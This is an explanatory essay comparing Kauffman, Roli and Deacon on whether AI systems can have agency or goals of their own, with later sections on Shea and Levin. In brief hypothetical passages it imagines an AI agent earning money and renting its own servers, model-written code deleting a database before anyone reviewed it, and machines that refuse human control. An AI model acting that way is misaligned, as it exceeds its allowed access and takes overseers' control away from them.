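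The engine block example does not show that any behaviour is uncomputable. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) observe that nobody has proved undecidability in nature itself. The existing proofs concern models that contain some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, which the physical world may not have. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also distinguish a system that a computer can model from a system that is a computer. A program can model the governor on a steam engine, for example, but the governor regulates the engine without calculating anything. An organism could likewise differ greatly from a computer and still do nothing that a computer couldn't reproduce. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands want scientists to investigate non-algorithmic cognition, but they treat it as an open possibility.

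### The appeal to quantum mind

If people can see new uses and computers can't, people must have something that computers lack. Kauffman and Roli (2023) answer that the mind is partly quantum. They argue that a statement can be both possibly true and possibly false, though it cannot be both true and false. They infer that no system governed by classical physics can model affordances, because affordances are possibilities. They suggest that the brain becomes entangled with its surroundings, and that the mind then collapses the combined quantum state into a single outcome. On this account, the person experiences that outcome, and the relevant uses "light up".

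The inference fails, because a weather program on an ordinary computer can represent both rain and no rain as possible without contradiction. Quantum physics alone wouldn't make the mind non-algorithmic either, because a standard quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine could compute given enough time. Kauffman and Roli therefore need a further assumption, and they propose that the mind can influence how the quantum state collapses.

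As evidence, Kauffman and Roli cite Kauffman and Radin's *Is Brain-Mind Quantum?* (2021). Some of its data come from random number generators around the world, which supposedly behaved less randomly during public events such as the death of Nelson Mandela. Other data come from 28 experiments in which people tried to change, by thought alone, the pattern that light makes after passing through two slits. Kauffman and Roli report that these results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they also mention telepathy and precognition. But faulty equipment or selective analysis could still explain the results, and effects this extraordinary need much better support. The two arguments in the 2022 paper do not rely on any of this evidence.

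### The results of 2026

Roli and colleagues use mathematics to illustrate what algorithms lack. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared his work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. They say such an insight "is not algorithmic".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers in much the same way as the determinant. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, while the number needed for the determinant does not.

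Roli and colleagues could reply that the models merely searched among deductions, since a proof is a deduction. But Wiles's proof is a deduction too. If an algorithm can find proofs this difficult, a mathematician's success in finding one is not evidence of a non-algorithmic ability, though Wiles may still have worked very differently from the models.

ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on the argument from novelty, because it tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 per cent on the same setup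 that month, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The ARC-AGI-3 environments are software, so their designers put in every opportunity they contain. Roli and colleagues criticize Avida, a simulation of evolving digital organisms, for this. But in ARC-AGI-3 the opportunities are built into the environments, not the model, which has to find them. The scores therefore count against the claim that an algorithm cannot cope outside a world its own designers defined for it. They are weaker evidence about improvising with real engine blocks, where nobody has limited what might matter.

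Neither result affects the argument from goals. Proving a theorem does not renew a model's chips or power supply, and even a perfect score would not give the model anything to lose.

In their 2022 paper, Roli and colleagues call fears of AGI as a threat to humanity "greatly exaggerated", because a machine that wants nothing will not want to replace anyone. They still think AI can do harm, and they call for regulation. They worry most about social change and people losing their own agency to narrow algorithms. But a machine can do great damage without wanting anything in their sense, if it is good enough at pursuing a goal that someone gave it. Of their two arguments, only the one from novelty would limit how good it could become, and that argument is the weaker one.

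### Programs that copy themselves

Kauffman's theory of the origin of life makes it harder for him to dismiss software, because he and Roli count self-reproducing computer programs, including Fontana's, as support for the theory.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs. They repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result so that the programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and then split them apart again. Nothing in the setup rewarded copying, but stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

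Kauffman and Roli describe the outcome as collectively autocatalytic sets. But the program that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues analyze copies itself without help from other programs. Fontana had to ban such self-copying programs before collective sets emerged.

Later work from the same Google team weakens the support further. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that could spot a self-copying program before it spread. The soup went through about 5 million programs before the first one appeared. Generating completely random programs required about 29 million, but random programs with a better mix of instructions required only 450,000, and a small further adjustment cut this to 94,000. Interaction between programs mattered for the copier's spread but was not an especially good way to find one. In this system, at least, the web of mutual catalysis in Kauffman's theory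 plays little part in producing the first copier.

If Kauffman accepts these programs as examples of autocatalysis, he has to rely on thermodynamic work to exclude software, because he can no longer argue that it doesn't reproduce. The programs rewrite one another's code, but they do not rebuild the computer or obtain its electricity. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the soup runs on a fixed interpreter, the software that executes the programs. A cell, by contrast, makes the enzymes that run its chemistry. Kauffman and Roli say that the distinction between hardware and software vanishes in a system with constraint closure.

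This argument is against agency in software that runs on machines other people maintain, and it doesn't require organisms to do anything uncomputable. Roli and colleagues cite a computer model of a self-producing organisation that the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen devised. Although the model is not alive, it suggests that a physical system could have such an organisation and still behave in a computable way. Roli and colleagues also allow that engineers might go beyond present AI by building robots from living cells. This prospect worries them, because a machine that really chose its own goals might not share human interests or submit to human control.

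## How does Deacon's case against AI agency differ, and have the two men answered each other?

Deacon agrees with Kauffman that an AI system has nothing at stake, but his argument is mostly about meaning. He holds that the signs a computer carries, such as words, mean something only to a living interpreter. He doesn't argue that algorithms can't find new uses for things.

### Why a sign needs an interpreter

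In March 2023 Deacon gave a talk at New York University on the difference between computing and thinking. According to the summary in NYU Humanities' *Signs of Artificial Life* (2023), he said that two oversimplified assumptions, one about information and one about symbols, hide the difference.

Deacon thinks that people use the word "information" for three different things. He explains them in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 157*, an interview about *Incomplete Nature*:

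- **Signal capacity.** The mathematician Claude Shannon compared the variety of signals that a channel could carry with the variety that arrives. Engineers can calculate this without knowing what any message means.
- **Physical evidence.** A snow crystal has an improbable shape because of how it grew while falling, so a scientist can work back from the shape to the process.
- **Significance.** Some differences matter to a system because they help or harm it.

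People often talk about computers as if a machine that stores many signals must also understand some of them. Deacon gives the example of a faulty computer that fills its screen with random characters. The user sees noise, but the person repairing the machine sees evidence of the fault. The same characters can therefore mean different things, depending on who reads them and why.

He makes a similar point about a thermostat. A change in the room's temperature bends a metal strip, the strip tips a switch, and the switch starts the furnace, which changes the temperature again. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who influenced Deacon, defined information as a difference that makes a difference, and the thermostat fits the definition. But "make a difference" can also mean "matter", and Deacon argues that nothing matters to the thermostat, because events can be good or bad only for something that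 has to keep itself in existence. He concludes that only a teleodynamic system can interpret a sign, and that computers can't, because they do nothing to maintain themselves.

Deacon disputes the assumption that a word is just a token linked to a thing by convention. He follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of sign. A portrait resembles its subject, a fever is physically connected to illness, and a word refers by convention. Deacon holds that people can use words for absent things only because word use grows out of the other two kinds of sign. A child might learn the word "fever", for example, after feeling a hot forehead. A model trained only on text has just the words and their relations to one another.

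Developers can partly address this second complaint by giving a model a camera or a robot body, which supplies likenesses and physical connections. This would not address the first complaint, because on Deacon's account a fever is a sign of illness only for something that interprets it as one, and a camera gives the model nothing to gain or lose.

Deacon's argument depends more on Kauffman's argument from goals than it first appears to. If an interpreter must by definition have a stake in continuing to exist, then an AI system lacks an interpreter because it lacks that stake, and these are not two separate defects. The definition is also disputable. A navigation program uses a map to stand for roads, and it sends cars the wrong way when the map is out of date. Deacon could reply that this is an error only by the driver's standards. That is plausible, but he would be conceding that the program's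 map can be accurate or inaccurate, even if this matters only to the driver.

### Simulated intelligence

In the 2025 Hunger for Wholeness interview *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*, Deacon called "artificial intelligence" a terrible name and proposed "simulation of intelligence" instead. Astronomers can simulate planetary orbits, he said, but the simulation contains no gravity, mass or velocity. Similarly, he sees no mind or value in AI, and no truth or falsity, "only that which we impose on it".

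Deacon's analogy fits some abilities better than others. Simulated gravity doesn't pull on anything, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a program that simulates a chess player can win real games. Wanting to stay alive seems closer to gravity, since it depends on what a body is doing, while solving problems seems closer to arithmetic. The analogy therefore supports Deacon's claim that AI has no stake in anything, but not a claim that AI cannot solve hard problems.

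Deacon also thinks that brains work differently from computers. In *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, the second part of his Hunger for Wholeness interview, he gave "Why Computers Don't Think and Brains Don't Compute" as a subtitle for a future book. He had explained the idea earlier on The Jim Rutt Show. In the computing model of the mind, a representation is a state, such as a pattern of switch settings. Deacon compares a thought to a melody or a flame, which exists only while something is happening.

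But a running program is also a process. An engineer can pause a program and restart it later without loss, while nobody can pause a flame. That difference isn't enough to exclude computers from agency, because Deacon's own autogen does nothing while its shell is closed. His better point is that a brain's activity helps to feed and protect the body that keeps the brain alive, and each neuron also has to keep itself going while other neurons disturb it. Deacon thinks that feeling arises from this disturbance and the work of responding to it. That explanation is much more speculative than his observation that computers don't maintain themselves, and the case against AI agency doesn't depend on it.

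### Language models as cultural DNA

Deacon has also proposed a more positive account of language models. Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025), in *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, compare a model's role in human culture with the role of DNA in a cell. They base the comparison on four features:

1. Compression: DNA preserves patterns that have been useful to cells, and a language model preserves patterns in what people have written.
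2. Externalisation: the patterns sit in a medium outside the activity that produced them. Pourdavood and colleagues call the patterns in a language model "fossils" of meaningful activity.
3. Decompression: something has to unpack the stored patterns before they can have any effect.
4. Recursion: people interpret what a model produces, and their new ideas re-enter the culture.

Pourdavood and colleagues compare language models to DNA, which does nothing unless a cell reads it. In their comparison, people take the role of the cell. They recommend using the models to generate hypotheses playfully, in a simulated setting where mistakes do little harm. They reject both the idea that a model is an autonomous intelligence and the idea that it is "mere programmed mimicry". This separates Deacon somewhat from Jaeger, who uses the label "algorithmic mimicry".

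The analogy fits a chatbot whose user reads every answer. It fits less well when a model writes a program that another machine runs before anyone has looked at it. Deacon could say that this is still only cause and effect, as in the thermostat, until the result matters to somebody. But if the result is a deleted database, people would discover what the output meant to them only after it had acted, which is not how a cell relates to its DNA.

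By May 2026 Deacon was calling current language models a "deep fake" of intelligence, in an interview with The Trajectory (*Terrence Deacon*, 2026). His reason, as the host, Daniel Faggella, summarises it, is that they simulate language convincingly "without wanting, knowing, or caring about what is true". However, a system that doesn't care about truth may still give true answers.

### Where the two men differ on AI

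| | Kauffman and his co-authors | Deacon |
|---|---|---|
| What AI lacks | A stake in continuing, and openness to new uses | A stake in continuing, and so the ability to interpret signs |
| Source of the limit | Algorithms themselves, as well as the lack of self-maintenance | The physical organisation of computers |
| Could people build an agent? | Possibly, for example from living cells | A very simple one, if chemists can make an autogen |
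| Main worry about AI | Social disruption and people's loss of agency | Mistaking a reflection for a mind, and concentrated power |

Deacon shares the view of history behind Kauffman's argument from novelty, but he draws no conclusion from it about what an algorithm can discover. He told The Jim Rutt Show that modern electronics do work that nobody could have conceived of a thousand years ago, and that human ethics was not waiting in the world before it emerged.

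Deacon also uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem differently from some philosophers, who cite it to argue that minds can outdo machines. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Deacon told Hunger for Wholeness that this suggests why there is time, because a consistent universe must be incomplete, so something is always still to come. His argument is only an analogy, since the theorem is about formal systems and not universes, but it doesn't concern the limits of computers.

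The two men disagree more sharply about quantum physics. Kauffman and Roli attribute the discovery of new uses to a partly quantum mind. Deacon thinks people turn to quantum theory to explain consciousness because both seem mysterious, and he doubts that one will explain the other. He looks for an explanation in how ordinary physical processes constrain one another, which requires fewer assumptions.

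Deacon and Kauffman are closer on how to build an agent than their remarks about computers suggest. Each has designed a molecular system that needs no living cells and that he thinks chemists could make. Deacon says that his, the autogen, would have much less agency than a bacterium, which stores energy and can go looking for more. A robot factory that rebuilt all its own machines is harder to classify. It might achieve Kauffman's constraint closure, but Deacon's theory also requires self-organising processes that constrain one another, and it is unclear whether machines following a stored design would qualify, however well they repaired themselves.

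Deacon's fears about AI mainly concern its users. He told Hunger for Wholeness that people risk the fate of Narcissus, who died gazing at his own reflection because he took it for another person. A mirror is useful to people who know what it is, and Deacon hopes people will learn to combine AI's abilities with their own, though he accepts that they will lose some abilities in the process. He thinks Socrates was right that writing would weaken memory, but writing also let later generations know what Socrates thought. Roli and colleagues regard the loss of human agency to algorithms as a danger, whereas Deacon thinks cooperation usually involves some loss of autonomy, in evolution as well as in technology.

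Individuals can give up too much for a group. A worker bee gives up reproduction for the queen, and Deacon warns of a future in which totalitarians and large corporations are the "queen bees", which could happen even if AI has no goals. He thinks avoiding it requires giving most people enough security to experiment and cooperate.

### Purposes without organisms

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, accepts much of what Deacon and Kauffman say about present AI. In his view, AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but those purposes come from outside, while organisms have their own. He thinks this is true even when AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

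Shea differs from them about the future. He denies that only biology can give a system its own purposes, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop purposes of their own. He also points out that developers don't have to build such systems. They can make AI more powerful as a tool and leave living things as the only source of purpose.

An AI agent that earned money and rented its own servers would test the disagreement. Shea's position allows this to count as a step toward the agent having its own purposes. Kauffman and Deacon could answer that people still build and repair the servers. Most people depend on farmers, though, so the agent's dependence on others is not enough to support their answer. The relevant difference is that a person's body turns food into more of itself, whereas the program only pays for a machine.

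Some theorists call a system an agent whenever its behaviour fits a pattern of goals and means, while others look for real representations inside it. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that the second group should also require some unity of purpose. Deacon similarly asks what makes a collection of processes one individual, but he looks for the answer in their physical coupling. Both requirements are hard to meet for a language model that serves thousands of users at once, each with a different aim.

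### Levin's continuum

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, rejects the line Deacon and Kauffman draw between organisms and machines. *A Biophilosophical Dialogue* (2025), from the philosophy blog Footnotes2Plato, reports on a conference at which the contrast between Levin and Deacon stood out. Levin extends cognition all the way down to thermostats, which he regards as simple minds. Deacon insists on fundamental differences, and for him the thermostat is a standard example of a device to which nothing matters.

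Levin (2026) goes further in *Ingressing Minds*, proposing that bodies of every kind, natural or engineered, draw on a space of non-physical patterns, some of which are like mathematical truths and others kinds of mind. He suggests that a mind relates to its body as a mathematical fact relates to the physical events it shapes. He agrees with Deacon and Kauffman that traditional computational theories of mind are inadequate, but he concludes that living things are not the only ones that draw on these patterns.

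Part of Levin's case comes from engineered creatures that have no history of natural selection, yet have forms and behaviour of their own. His laboratory has helped to make some of them, including xenobots, small moving bodies made from frog cells. Such creatures are a problem for anyone who thinks that each new purpose needs its own history of selection, but much less of one for Deacon, whose autogen would have a purpose before any selection had taken place. They are also weak evidence about silicon, because their living cells already maintain themselves. And if every physical object has some degree of mind, Levin still needs a way to measure it before his view can settle whether a language model has more than a thermostat.

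### What contact there has been

Deacon and Kauffman know each other's work, but they do not appear to have debated AI in public. Deacon quoted Kauffman in *Incomplete Nature*, and both men later contributed to *Beyond Mechanism* (Henning and Scarfe, 2013), a collection on alternatives to mechanistic biology. Kauffman wrote the foreword, which is about evolution and the limits of physical law, and Deacon and Tyrone Cashman wrote a chapter called "Teleology versus Mechanism in Biology: Beyond Self-Organization". Writing the foreword to a collection with so many contributors doesn't commit Kauffman to Deacon's theory.

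The two men's closest documented contact on AI came through a 2022 paper by Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, for which the journal names Deacon as one of two referees. This doesn't show that he agreed with the paper, since referees often approve arguments they wouldn't make themselves. The paper cites none of Deacon's work, although his account of agency was clearly relevant.

Other people have done more to connect the two men. Jaeger later cited them side by side. Robert Logan wrote with Kauffman and then reviewed Deacon's book. Philip Clayton, Kauffman's co-author in 2006, has two chapters in *Beyond Mechanism*. Jim Rutt, a friend of Kauffman's, opened his interview with Deacon by promising that Kauffman would feature substantially in it. Deacon then discussed the link between work and constraints, but neither speaker mentioned Kauffman again.

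Deacon and Kauffman seem never to have appeared together in a talk, panel or interview, though both have had such conversations with other people. Deacon debated the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles at the NYU Humanities symposium in 2023. Levin has discussed closely related subjects with each man in separate recordings. Footnotes2Plato's *Goals Go All the Way Down* (2025) responds to his dialogue with Deacon. One of Levin's discussions with Kauffman and Katherine Peil Kauffman, Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion with Stuart Kauffman and Katherine Peil Kauffman 2*, includes a segment on machines and wholes.
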